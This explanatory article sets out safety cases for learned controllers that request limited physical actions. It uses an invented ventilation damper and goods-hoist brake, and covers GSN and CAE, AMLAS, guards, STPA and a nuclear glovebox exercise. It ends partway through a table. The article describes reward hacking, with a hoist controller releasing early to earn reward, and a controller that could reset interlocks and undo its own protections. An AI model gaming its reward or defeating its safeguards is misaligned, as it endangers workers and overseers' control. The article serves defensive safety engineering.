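# Safety cases for machine-learning controllers that request limited physical actions

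## What a safety case is, and what it means for a controller to request an action

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, railways, aircraft makers and oil companies write them, often because a regulation or standard requires it. Learned controllers are a newer subject for safety cases. Their behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error, rather than from written rules. Some learned controllers cannot operate equipment directly. Instead, they request actions, such as closing a damper slightly or releasing a brake, and a request has no physical effect until something else, such as software, a hard-wired switch or a person, allows it.

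No system is free of risk, so "acceptably" needs a standard. The US National Academies (2025), in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, treat risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and count a system as safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so the same aircraft can have different tolerable risks in commercial and military service. The British standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (2022), in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, expects an operator to list the options for reducing a risk and to show that each one it rejected was either less effective than the one it chose or grossly disproportionate.

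### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. One example from the Office for Nuclear Regulation is the claim that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence consists of facts that bear on the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument explains why those facts are enough to support the claim. A folder of test reports without claims is not yet a safety case, and the regulator tells its inspectors to be wary of assessing such a folder.

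*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a small example, a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump "is adequately safe for routine use". This claim can't be tested until three of its terms are defined. The design document specifies which pump the claim covers, and the user's guide and treatment guidelines define routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). These definitions are the context of the claim, and the claim applies only within that context.

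The author then splits the claim into one for each hazard in the pump's hazard log, which lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each new claim states that the pump's makers have adequately addressed that risk. The author keeps splitting until a document or a test result can directly support each claim at the bottom. The argument depends on the hazard log being complete, which is an assumption, a statement that the author relies on without proving it. If the log omits a hazard, the top claim can be false even if the evidence for the other hazards is flawless.

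Arguments of this kind are mostly inductive, so they make the conclusion probable, not certain. Hawkins traces their form to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s included "rebuttals", the circumstances in which a claim would fail, among the parts of an argument. Hawkins also wants writers to separate two kinds of argument that they tend to mix. A risk argument covers the chain of causes that leads to a hazard and what interrupts it. A confidence argument covers whether to believe the risk argument, including whether the people who ran the tests were competent. When writers mix the two, the documents become long and readers struggle to find the reason that nobody will get hurt.

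Safety cases grew out of accidents. After a fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957, Britain passed its first Nuclear Installations Act and set up a nuclear inspectorate, according to NEI Magazine. The Flixborough chemical factory exploded in 1974, and in 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea, killing 167 people. The public inquiry into Piper Alpha made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations requiring this came into force on 31 May 1993, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

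### Two ways of drawing the argument

Early safety cases made their argument almost entirely in prose, which readers found hard to follow, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. That paper describes research at the University of York, which had an interest in the comparison because it had developed the replacement, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN, which York began developing in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. Its current reference is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The main alternative is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the safety consultancy Adelard developed. The two share most of their ideas and differ in vocabulary.

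| Idea | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| What the author asserts | Goal, a rectangle | Claim |
| Why the supporting points suffice | Strategy, a parallelogram | Argument |
| Tests, analyses, records | Solution, a circle that refers to the document | Evidence |
| Scope and definitions | Context | Text within the claim, or an "other" node |
| What the author takes as true without support | Assumption, an oval marked A | A claim with no justification under it |

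In a GSN diagram, arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach context and assumptions. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed, which helps reviewers find gaps. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

CAE has fewer symbols, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes even the argument element optional where the reasoning is plain to the intended reader. Fuller versions of CAE add the side-claim, which justifies the step from the lower claims to the higher one. In the insulin pump example, "the log lists every credible hazard" could be a side-claim. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats any assumption that needs explicit justification as a side-claim. Published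 outlines often leave side-claims out to save space. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) does this, but warns that a real application would need them in full.

An argument written in either notation can still be false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that a goal structure only documents what its author asserts, and leaves the reader to judge whether the support is adequate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation cautions that a detailed CAE structure can create an illusion of rigour. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is a notorious example of a poor safety case, though the problem was not its notation. The RAF lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, and in his report on the accident, which Hawkins quotes, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise".

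### Two invented examples

Two installations will make the rest concrete. Both are invented, and their figures are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

The learned controller requests movements of a damper, a movable plate in the duct that ventilates a solvent store. When the damper is fully open, 2,000 m³ of air pass through the store each hour, and airflow is proportional to opening. The solvents release vapour at 0.6 m³/h. The lower flammable limit, the smallest concentration of vapour in air that can burn, is 1% by volume, and the site allows at most 0.25%. The controller's requests can move the damper by at most 10 percentage points at a time, and at most once every five minutes.

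A brake holds a goods hoist, which is a lift that carries loads but no passengers. The learned controller requests 20,000 brake releases a year, about 55 a day. Releasing the brake is safe only if the motor is already holding the load and the gates to the shaft are shut.

### The path of a request

Suppose the damper is 60% open. Sensors report the state of the store and the damper's position. From these readings, the learned controller outputs a request to close the damper to 50%, but the damper has not moved yet.

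The request then goes to the runtime check, which is software outside the learned controller. The check compares the request with conditions that an engineer has written down, then admits, alters or refuses it. For example, it might change a request to close by 15 points into a request to close by 10.

The hardware interlock comes after the runtime check. It is a physical or hard-wired device, independent of the learned controller, that makes an action impossible unless set conditions hold. It need not interpret the request. For example, a switch that cuts power to the closing motor works the same way whatever the upstream software outputs. If the interlock allows the movement, the actuator, here a motor, turns the plate. Airflow drops from 1,200 to 1,000 m³/h, the air in the store begins to change, and the sensors measure the new state for the next round. At some sites, a person must also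 approve the request before it takes effect.

A controller that requests actions has more control over the equipment than one that advises and less than one that commands. A controller that advises shows its output on a screen, and the damper moves only if the operator moves it with her own controls. A controller that commands drives the actuator, and nothing between the two can refuse the action. The driving platform used as an illustration in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is close to commanding, because a decision component derives actions and the brakes, accelerator and steering carry them out. A controller that requests is connected to the equipment, but its output has no effect until something else allows it through.

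A controller's requests are effectively commands if the runtime check admits everything it receives, or if a maintenance crew has bridged the interlock and forgotten about it. The wiring diagram and documents alone therefore can't show whether a site's controller requests actions or commands them.

Refusing a request only helps if the equipment is then in a safe condition. The safe state is the condition the equipment goes to, or stays in, when a request is refused or power is lost. The hoist is in its safe state when its brake is applied. The damper's safe state is fully open, which lets the most air through. However, the simplest response to a bad request is to leave the plate where it is, and whether that is safe depends on its position.

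A demand is an occasion when a protective device has to act to prevent harm, and it is easily confused with a request. The hoist controller makes 20,000 requests a year, but on most of them the motor may well be holding the load with the gates shut, so the interlock has nothing to prevent. The interlock faces a demand only when a request to release arrives in the wrong conditions and nothing upstream has stopped it. Engineers often rate such a device by its probability of failing on demand, so how often demands arise matters as much as how reliable the device is.

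### Why a trained model resists the usual software argument

Engineers have an established way of arguing that conventional software is safe. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as working down through three levels. Requirements describe what the system should bring about in the world, for instance that vapour in the store stays under the site limit. A specification describes how the system will do that, for instance by opening the damper a set amount when a reading passes a set value. The implementation is the code. Engineers show that the specification satisfies the requirements and that the code satisfies the specification. They must also show that any code the requirements did not call for, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

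This work is needed because testing alone can't provide enough confidence in high-risk systems. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the best estimate is that it has roughly an even chance of surviving another *n* hours. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to the airliner target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and get around 115,000 years of testing. If there are good prior reasons to think the software is free of faults, the same *n* hours support a prediction of about 10*n* hours. The same reasoning applies to a damper in a solvent store, though a damper needs far less reliability than an airliner.

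For a learned controller, the descent breaks partway because there is no written specification. Paterson and colleagues describe the problem for supervised learning, where a model trains on examples with known answers. The developers have pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), each an input and its correct output. They assume that some unknown function *f* produced the outputs, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f*. A checker cannot compare *h* with *f* because nobody has *f*, and if anyone could write it down there would be little reason to train a model. The checker does have the examples, so AMLAS, the assurance method that the paper introduces, treats the data as a stand-in for the specification. Controllers that learn by trial and error are in a similar position, but with a reward signal instead of labelled examples.

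Examples make a poor specification because they don't define what a controller should do in situations they leave out. If a ventilation controller is trained on a year of records with no spill in them, its response to a spill is an accidental result of training. The National Academies conclude that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. Such inputs are also hard to detect with existing methods. Reading the model doesn't help much either, since a large neural network is millions or billions of numbers with no line that corresponds to "open when vapour rises". The network in a damper controller could be far smaller, perhaps small enough to run on a fine grid of all its inputs, but an engineer would still need a written specification to compare the outputs with.

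Bloomfield and Rushby respond by surrounding the model with simpler components, which they call guards, and trying to argue, with few or no assumptions about the model, that the whole system is safe. They admit that this is hard when the guard itself has to perceive a complicated world, as in a self-driving car that must recognise other vehicles. It is easier for dampers and hoists, where an ordinary switch can detect a shut gate. The missing specification is also less of a problem for a guard than for the model, because people can often write down what must never happen without knowing the best action at each moment. For example, the condition for releasing the hoist brake can be written in one sentence, without specifying when a release would be useful.

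## How the overall argument divides the work between the model and its protections

The top claim in the hoist's safety case is that the load moves only when movement is safe. The author has to support this claim even though the requests come from a model without a written specification. The evidence can be about the model, the equipment between the model and the brake, or both. That choice determines how reliable the interlock has to be and how much of the case needs redoing when the model changes.

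### The claim tree for the hoist brake

Six claims support the top one.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What happens to the top claim if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The bounds on releases, and the conditions for allowing one, are right | Hazard analysis, brake and motor calculations, review by people who run and repair hoists | It fails, even if every device works |
| The controller rarely makes unsafe requests | Tests that start from awkward conditions, records of the requests that the check refused | It gets weaker, because the check and the interlock have more to stop |
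| The runtime check and the interlock stop the unsafe requests that do arrive | Analysis of the check's code, tests that feed it bad requests, regular tests of the interlock, a search for faults that could disable both | It survives if one device still works. If neither does, an unsafe request releases the brake |
| Operators refuse unsafe requests wherever the case relies on their confirmation | Trials that mix safe and unsafe requests, records of refusals | It fails for any hazard that only the operator could have seen |
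| The controller can't perform the non-automated functions, such as resetting the interlock after a trip | Wiring and network drawings, attempts to reach the reset from the controller's computer | It loses most of its support, because the controller could undo its own protections |
| The case stays valid as the model, the hoist and the site change | Change records, repeat tests, monitoring in service | It may have been true on the first day and be false now, without anyone knowing |

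The tree covers movements that shouldn't happen. If the controller doesn't request a release when it should, that is a separate problem, and on a hoist it usually causes a delay.

Some of these claims have no backup. If "motor holding, gates shut" is an incomplete condition for a safe release, the check and the interlock will enforce the wrong rule even if they work perfectly. Suppose a badly stacked load is leaning against the shaft wall. Moving it would be dangerous even with the motor holding and the gates shut. Testing the interlock would not reveal this, because the interlock would pass every test.

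The claims about unsafe requests, the check and the interlock do back each other up, and simple arithmetic shows by how much:

unsafe releases per year = 20,000 × *p* × *c* × *i*

*p* is the fraction of requests that are unsafe, *c* is the fraction of unsafe requests that the check wrongly admits, and *i* is the fraction of those that the interlock then fails to block. The figures used here only illustrate the arithmetic. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, *c* is 1 in 100 and *i* is 1 in 1,000, the controller makes 20 unsafe requests a year. Of these, 0.2 a year get past the check and 0.0002 a year release the brake, which is one unsafe release in 5,000 years.

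Measuring the check and the interlock separately and multiplying the results is wrong if the same fault can disable both. Suppose they read the same gate switch, and a stuck switch causes half of the check's misses. The interlock then misses at least half of the unsafe requests that reach it, so *i* is at least 0.5, and the hoist has an unsafe release about every ten years. The model is unchanged, and each device may still perform very well when tested alone.

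### Two ways to divide the work

A protections-only case assumes the model could request anything and relies on everything else for safety, so *p* in the formula becomes 1. With the same check and interlock, and with separate switches, the estimate rises from one unsafe release in 5,000 years to one in five years. To return to the original estimate, the two devices together must let through one-thousandth as many unsafe requests.

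Setting *p* to 1 overstates the risk in one respect, because even a broken model will often make requests at harmless moments. But 20,000 is too low, because it is the number of requests the controller makes when working normally. A model that can request anything could make a request every second. A protections-only case therefore also needs a limit on the number of requests, enforced by something outside the model.

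This approach is attractive because most of the evidence is about switches, relays and short programs, which engineers already know how to assess. The argument also holds after retraining, provided that the new model can't do anything physically new. However, the protections have to be very good, and someone has to be able to write down the unsafe conditions and measure them without the model's help. Strict protections can also block so many harmless requests that the controller stops being useful.

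A shared case claims some reliability for the model as well, such as no more than one unsafe request in 1,000. This permits cheaper or less restrictive protections, and may be the only option where the protections can't detect danger better than the model. However, the claim about the model needs a great deal of evidence, which may no longer apply if the model or its surroundings change. It also needs an argument that the model and its protections won't fail at the same time. For instance, a failing gate sensor could cause the controller to make an unsafe request and the check to allow it.

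A safety case can legitimately trade reliability between the model and its protections. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that backup from components without machine learning may reduce the evidence needed about the model. They also want the allocation to account for human oversight, including automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. When two teams share the case, each may relax its own target by relying on the other. The model's developers may accept one unsafe request in 100 because there is an interlock, while the interlock's designers choose a cheaper device because they were told to expect one in 1,000. Each team's document can look reasonable while the hoist is ten times less safe than either team believes. Someone therefore has to be responsible for calculating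 the combined risk from both teams' figures.

### A robotic glovebox whose AI is assumed to fail

British regulators have tried out something close to the protections-only approach on a machine with much worse hazards than a hoist. *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency named after the government fund that supported the work, describes an eight-month exercise in 2023. The two regulators and people from the nuclear industry discussed possible uses of AI in a "regulatory sandbox", where a company can explore a proposal with its regulator before any formal decision.

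One of these uses was a glovebox, a sealed enclosure in which technicians handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. In the proposal, robotic arms would replace the technicians' hands. In one version the group considered, a person would drive the arms remotely and the AI would push back through the controls to prevent collisions. In another, the AI would carry out whole tasks while a person supervised from a distance. The main hazards were a leak into the environment and harm to the operator.

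Adelard wrote a mock safety case to start the discussion. Its top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Adelard replaced this with the more testable claim that the system meets its requirements, and added a side-claim that meeting them is enough to make the top claim true. The side-claim depended on the safety, security and environmental requirements being adequate. Adelard split the claim that the system meets its requirements into two claims, that it meets them at the start and that it continues to meet them later. Participants then chose four topics to examine in depth: a numerical claim for the AI, the design of the whole system, the relationship between people and the AI, and later modifications.

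The group thought it was not yet possible to put a reliability number on the AI component, and that such a number could encourage the wrong behaviour. It pointed to earlier failed attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the standard grade for how dependable a safety function is. The regulators' report recommends that where failure could have significant consequences, users should set the AI's probability of failure to 1 until there are methods for assessing its uncertainty. The group was more open to numbers for the robot as a whole, and suggested that many hours of industrial operation might help support modest reliability claims.

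The argument assumes that the AI fails, so the enclosure has to withstand whatever the arms can do. The group concluded that the key change for autonomous operation was to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the designers could postulate the arm exerting in a fault. It also discussed weaker arms, and a layout in which the arms can't hit the containment. This is good safety engineering because the main comparison is between the arm's greatest force and the wall's strength, and an engineer can calculate and test both without examining the neural network.

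However, a strong wall addresses only the hazards that involve the wall. At the first workshop, someone asked whether the robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or might introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and can help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A containment that resists every blow from the arm prevents neither. The safety case therefore still needs the claim that the bounds are right. Setting the AI's failure probability to 1 makes this claim more important, because the list of things a failed AI might do now has to be complete.

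ONR and the Environment Agency also report ideas for smaller protections. A system without AI could confirm the arm's movements one at a time. If the AI fails, the equipment should go to a safe state automatically, leaving the operator enough time to decide what to do next. The group did not want safety to depend on a person spotting the problem and taking over.

The group advised locking the algorithm and controlling any later changes to it. It thought a system that keeps learning in service could be used as an aid with no safety role, but would be hard to justify for anything else. Continuous learning might also conflict with guidance on two conditions of a British nuclear site licence, one on modifications to existing plant and the other on operating instructions.

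Locking the model is useful even though everyone assumes it will fail, because some of the protections depend on how it tends to behave. A wall that can withstand any blow works whichever version of the model is running, but the group worried that drift in the AI's behaviour could inadvertently defeat the less physical protections. A locked model also lets operators gain experience with something that doesn't change. The exercise is evidence of what experienced people would want to see in such a case, but it produced no working glovebox or test results, and the regulators stress that none of the findings are formal regulatory positions.

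### AMLAS and the case for the model

A shared case needs evidence about the model, which the glovebox group decided to do without. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for producing that evidence. Its six stages run alongside development, and each ends with a piece of argument in GSN that the developers fill in with their own evidence. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a component that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

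| Stage | What the argument has to establish | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment | It must detect a sign in 95% of frames when the car is within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements are a valid translation of the safety requirements | It must score at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, including in rain, fog and glare |
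| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The images come from Germany, so developers remove signs that British roads don't have |
| 4. Learning | The development method is suitable, and the model passes the developers' own tests | Developers choose between models by weighing missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Testers add hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light |
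| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements in the real equipment | Testers repeat their checks after compressing the model to fit the car's computer |

A lot can go wrong in the second stage's translation. The accuracy measure, mean average precision, combines how many signs the model finds, how many it reports that aren't there and how well it locates them. It doesn't directly measure whether the car will brake correctly, so the developers must show that a model scoring 0.90 meets the original requirements, including placing each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. For the hoist, the equivalent mistake would be to report that the controller makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, because if most decisions are easy, nearly all of the errors could fall in the few seconds when a gate is opening.

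The original requirement also depends on the rest of the car. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the car can miss the sign in some of them and still stop. AMLAS takes the result of this reasoning as an input, and its argument explicitly assumes that the wider safety process allocated the right requirements. If that assumption is false, the developers can complete all six stages properly and still produce an unsafe car. In the hoist's tree, AMLAS therefore mainly supports the claim that unsafe requests are rare. Its last stage also helps keep the case valid, because it includes monitoring the model in service and switching to another component or mode if the model stops meeting its requirements.

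Teams have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system, an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians, and the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were the hardest on the AI Clinician, where doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was. These projects are evidence that people can follow the method, but not that a model with an AMLAS argument causes fewer accidents than one without. Paterson and colleagues still consider two questions open, namely how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data in terms of safety.

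### What changes when the controller learns by trial and error

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning. A hoist or damper controller is more likely to use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward, usually in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, under the name AMLAS-RL.

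The scoping stage stays the same. In the requirements stage, a single action is hard to label as safe or unsafe because the harm may come many steps later, so the requirements describe whole sequences of behaviour and overlap with those of the complete system. The data stage produces three plans instead of datasets: a training plan, a test plan for the developers, and a verification plan that an independent team writes and withholds from the developers. The simulator now supplies the data, so the developers must argue that it behaves like the real world and covers enough of it. In the learning stage, the developers must also record the reward function with their other design choices. During deployment, the team logs the sequences of states leading up to an error rather than isolated wrong outputs.

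Much of this defends against reward hacking, where the controller earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. A hoist controller rewarded for fast deliveries might learn to request a release while the gates are still closing. Its reward would still be high, so the verification team has to measure safety separately.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones that could damage the goods. The developers tested it in 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran 500 more, then 250 that began with the vehicle close to the obstacle. The team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 trials and used model-checking software to calculate the same quantities.

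| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collides in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

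The vehicle passed every general test but missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage and revising the plans. Random starts rarely put the vehicle near the obstacle, so good average results hid the weakness. Testers of the hoist controller should therefore start many trials with a gate half closed or the motor just starting to lose its grip on the load.

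The passes are less convincing than they look. In 1,000 trials, chance alone typically moves a result near 60% by about 1.5 percentage points, so 60.2% is weak evidence that the true figure is above 60%, and 57.6% is similarly weak evidence that it is below. The requirement on unsafe zones sets a limit for each mission, but the results are averages, and an average of 15.9 steps is compatible with many missions exceeding 20.

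The printed formulas also contain mistakes. The model-checking formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The results suggest the software did what its developers intended, but these mistakes are easy to make in a safety case, and someone other than the author should check the formulas.

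Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that their data and learning stages overlap, because the reward influences which situations the controller explores and therefore what data it gets. They demonstrated their method only in simulation and leave a physical robot to future work. Because the vehicle failed verification, they could only describe the deployment stage. Although the method is meant to build confidence in the model, one remedy they suggest for a fault found during deployment is a shield outside the model that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one.

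### Adelard's guards and defeaters

Adelard's templates provide a detailed argument for how a model and its protections work together, which neither AMLAS nor the glovebox exercise does. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote them for Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, with autonomous vehicles and surveillance drones in mind. The top-level claims are that the requirements are right, that the system meets them now, and that it will continue to meet them. Adelard later used the same structure for the glovebox. A lower-level template covers a safety monitor, which combines a learned component with guards that detect trouble and recovery functions that respond to it.

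Each type of guard detects a different kind of problem. An environment guard detects conditions that the model's training didn't cover, such as poor light for a drone. A health guard detects signs of a problem in the model itself, such as an output that changes sharply when the input barely changes. A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed limits, such as "never release the brake with a gate open", and is the most familiar kind for a controller that requests actions. In its example, Adelard keeps machine learning out of the guards and the recovery functions so that engineers can verify them in conventional ways.

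A side-claim must show that the guards, the model and the recovery functions produce safe behaviour in combination. Bloomfield and colleagues regard this as the important part of the argument, and a list of separate test reports leaves it out. For the hoist, the side-claim would have to show that the guard detects an open gate, that the brake applies before the load has moved far, and that one stuck switch can't defeat both protections. Independence also matters when several sensors vote. A majority vote of five sensors that each detect 90% of objects will detect 99.1% if the sensors fail independently, but all five may miss an object that was absent from all their training data.

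The templates also include defeaters, which are explicit reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a record of the brake releasing with the gate open. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the interlock tests all having taken place in a warm workshop when the hoist stands outdoors. The author answers each defeater with new evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim, so the diagram grows. Adelard collected many defeaters at workshops with outside experts. Examples include guards that respond too late and guards so sensitive that their interventions create new dangers.

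Defeaters are a good defence against the complacency that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case, because they make criticism a normal part of writing a safety case. But they depend on somebody thinking of the right objection, and Adelard describes finding them systematically as a research problem. An author can also fill a table with easy defeaters and answer them all.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, guards work only if the designers can find a region of operation that is both safe and useful, describe it in terms that are easier to verify than the model, and detect when the system is leaving it early enough to act. Even then, a model can behave erratically inside the region without triggering the guard. The damper controller could close the plate by ten points, open it again five minutes later, and repeat this all day. Every request would be within its bounds, but the motor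 would wear out early.

By these tests, the hoist is a good candidate for a protections-only case because its conditions are short and easy to measure. A self-driving car is a poor candidate, and the damper falls in between. A mechanical stop can prevent the damper's plate from closing too far whatever the model requests, but a guard that relies on the vapour reading can be no more reliable than the vapour sensor.

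The author of the hoist's safety case should still collect evidence about the model, even if the risk calculation doesn't use it. If the check refused 20 requests last year and has refused 20 this week, something has changed in the model, the sensors or the hoist. The protections may still be working well, but the engineers should find out what changed before anyone has to rely on the interlock.

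## Setting the bounds: which actions are limited, and by how much

Engineers derive the bounds from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the equipment could cause harm, because tests of the runtime check and the interlock can't show whether the bounds they enforce are right. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits controllers that request actions because it covers commands as well as broken parts. Its manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

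### From a hazard to a bound

Thomas (2019) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. For the solvent store, the loss is a fire and the hazard is vapour above the site limit of 0.25%. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the equipment and what information comes back to the controller. Next they look for unsafe control actions, and finally they work out how each could happen.

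Thomas (2013) lists four prompts for finding unsafe control actions: a necessary command that is not given; an unsafe command that is given; a command that comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; and an action that stops too soon or lasts too long.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Damper | Hoist brake |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Nothing opens the damper after a spill | Nothing applies the brake when the motor loses its hold |
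| Given when unsafe | A request closes the damper when airflow is already low | A request releases the brake with a gate open |
| Wrong timing or order | The damper closes while spilled solvent is still evaporating | The brake releases before the motor has taken the load |
| Wrong duration | The closing motor runs on past the 10 points requested | The brake stays released after the motor has let go |

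These entries are still too vague to enforce. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a tip sheet from a Japanese embedded-systems association, describes the handbook's remedy of writing each unsafe action in five parts: the controller, whether it gives the command or fails to, the command, the context, and the hazard. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic brake gives a brake command during a normal take-off, and the hazard is that the aircraft slows down after passing the speed by which the crew must decide whether to stop.

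One entry for the damper would be that the learned controller requests closing by 10 points when the damper is 20% open, which takes vapour above the site limit. The bound comes from the context. If solvent vapour enters at 0.6 m³/h, keeping it to 0.25% of the air takes 0.6 ÷ 0.0025 = 240 m³/h of airflow, which is a 12% opening. Any bounds that let the damper go below 12% are therefore wrong. For the brake, the same exercise produces the condition about the motor and the gates instead of a number.

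The last step of STPA matters because the same unsafe request can have different causes. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, separate errors in a system's picture of the world from decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. A damper controller might close the plate because a stuck sensor reports clean air, or it might do so despite an accurate reading because its training rewarded saving heat. A limit on the plate's position guards against both causes, whereas a rule that refuses closing requests when the vapour reading is high guards only against the bad decision.

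McDermid and colleagues also think it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within the conditions its designers intended. The 240 m³/h figure holds only while vapour enters at the normal rate, and a spill would change that rate.

### Refusing requests can't supply a missing action

Suppose a spill releases 15 m³/h of vapour, 25 times the normal rate, when the damper is 30% open. Assume the store holds 100 m³ of air and the vapour mixes evenly. If the damper stays where it is, the concentration rises towards 2.5% and passes the flammable limit of 1% in under five minutes. If the damper opens fully at the start, the concentration levels off at 0.75%, three times the site limit but below the flammable limit.

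A runtime check can refuse every request to close the damper during those five minutes and the store will still become flammable, because the damper has to be opened and the controller may never request that. If failing to take an action is dangerous, a component that isn't learned must be able to start it. Here that could be a vapour detector with a fixed threshold, wired to open the damper. With the threshold at the site limit, the vapour would reach it about 40 seconds after the spill began, though the detector and the motor would add further delays.

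The controller's bounds make things worse if they also limit how fast the damper opens. Even if the controller recognises the spill instantly and requests the most air its bounds allow, it can open the damper by only 10 percentage points every five minutes. The damper then takes half an hour to go from 30% to fully open, and the air in the store is flammable from about the fifth minute to the 24th. The detector's signal therefore has to bypass those limits.

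The problem is easier to solve for the hoist. Hoists commonly use a spring to apply the brake and electricity to hold it off, so a device that cuts power to the brake when the motor can no longer hold the load supplies the missing braking action.

Conditions that block dangerous actions can also block necessary ones. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. The aircraft's software blocked its braking devices until certain conditions indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. According to slides by Thomas (2018), these included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels skidded over the water. As a result, the wheel brakes came on four seconds late and the reverse thrusters nine seconds late, by which time the aircraft was 1,525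 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as its designers intended, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

### Which direction is safe

Bounds should be tight on movements away from the safe state and loose, or absent, on movements towards it. On the hoist, applying the brake usually leads to the safe state and releasing it leads away, so the learned controller needs permission only to release the brake. There are exceptions, such as when a worker is pinned under a stopped load, but people should carry out the rescue using a manual release.

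A damper's safe position depends on the hazard. It should be open if the hazard is solvent vapour, and shut if a fire could spread along the duct, since shutting it blocks the flames and reduces the supply of air. But if the duct is meant to extract smoke while people escape, the damper should be open.

The solvent store has at least the first two of these hazards, so "fully open" is the safe state only if something else deals with fire. One solution is a separate fire damper in the same duct, with no connection to the learned controller. A link that melts in heat holds this damper open, and a spring closes it when the link melts. But if the fire damper shuts by mistake, airflow drops to zero whatever the position of the controller's damper, and a failed fan has the same effect. Limiting the position of the controller's damper therefore limits airflow only while the rest of the duct works,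 so the safety case also needs a way to detect when airflow stops.

### The kinds of bound

Let Δₖ be the size of the *k*th action, *t*ₖ the time it starts and *d*ₖ how long it lasts. The damper's limits on size and frequency are its original ones. The other figures in this table are only examples.

| Bound on | Formula | Damper closing | Brake release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Δₖ ≤ Δmax | 10 points | None, since the brake is either on or off |
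| Rate | *t*ₖ₊₁ − *t*ₖ ≥ τ | One request every 5 minutes | A pause between releases, to limit heating |
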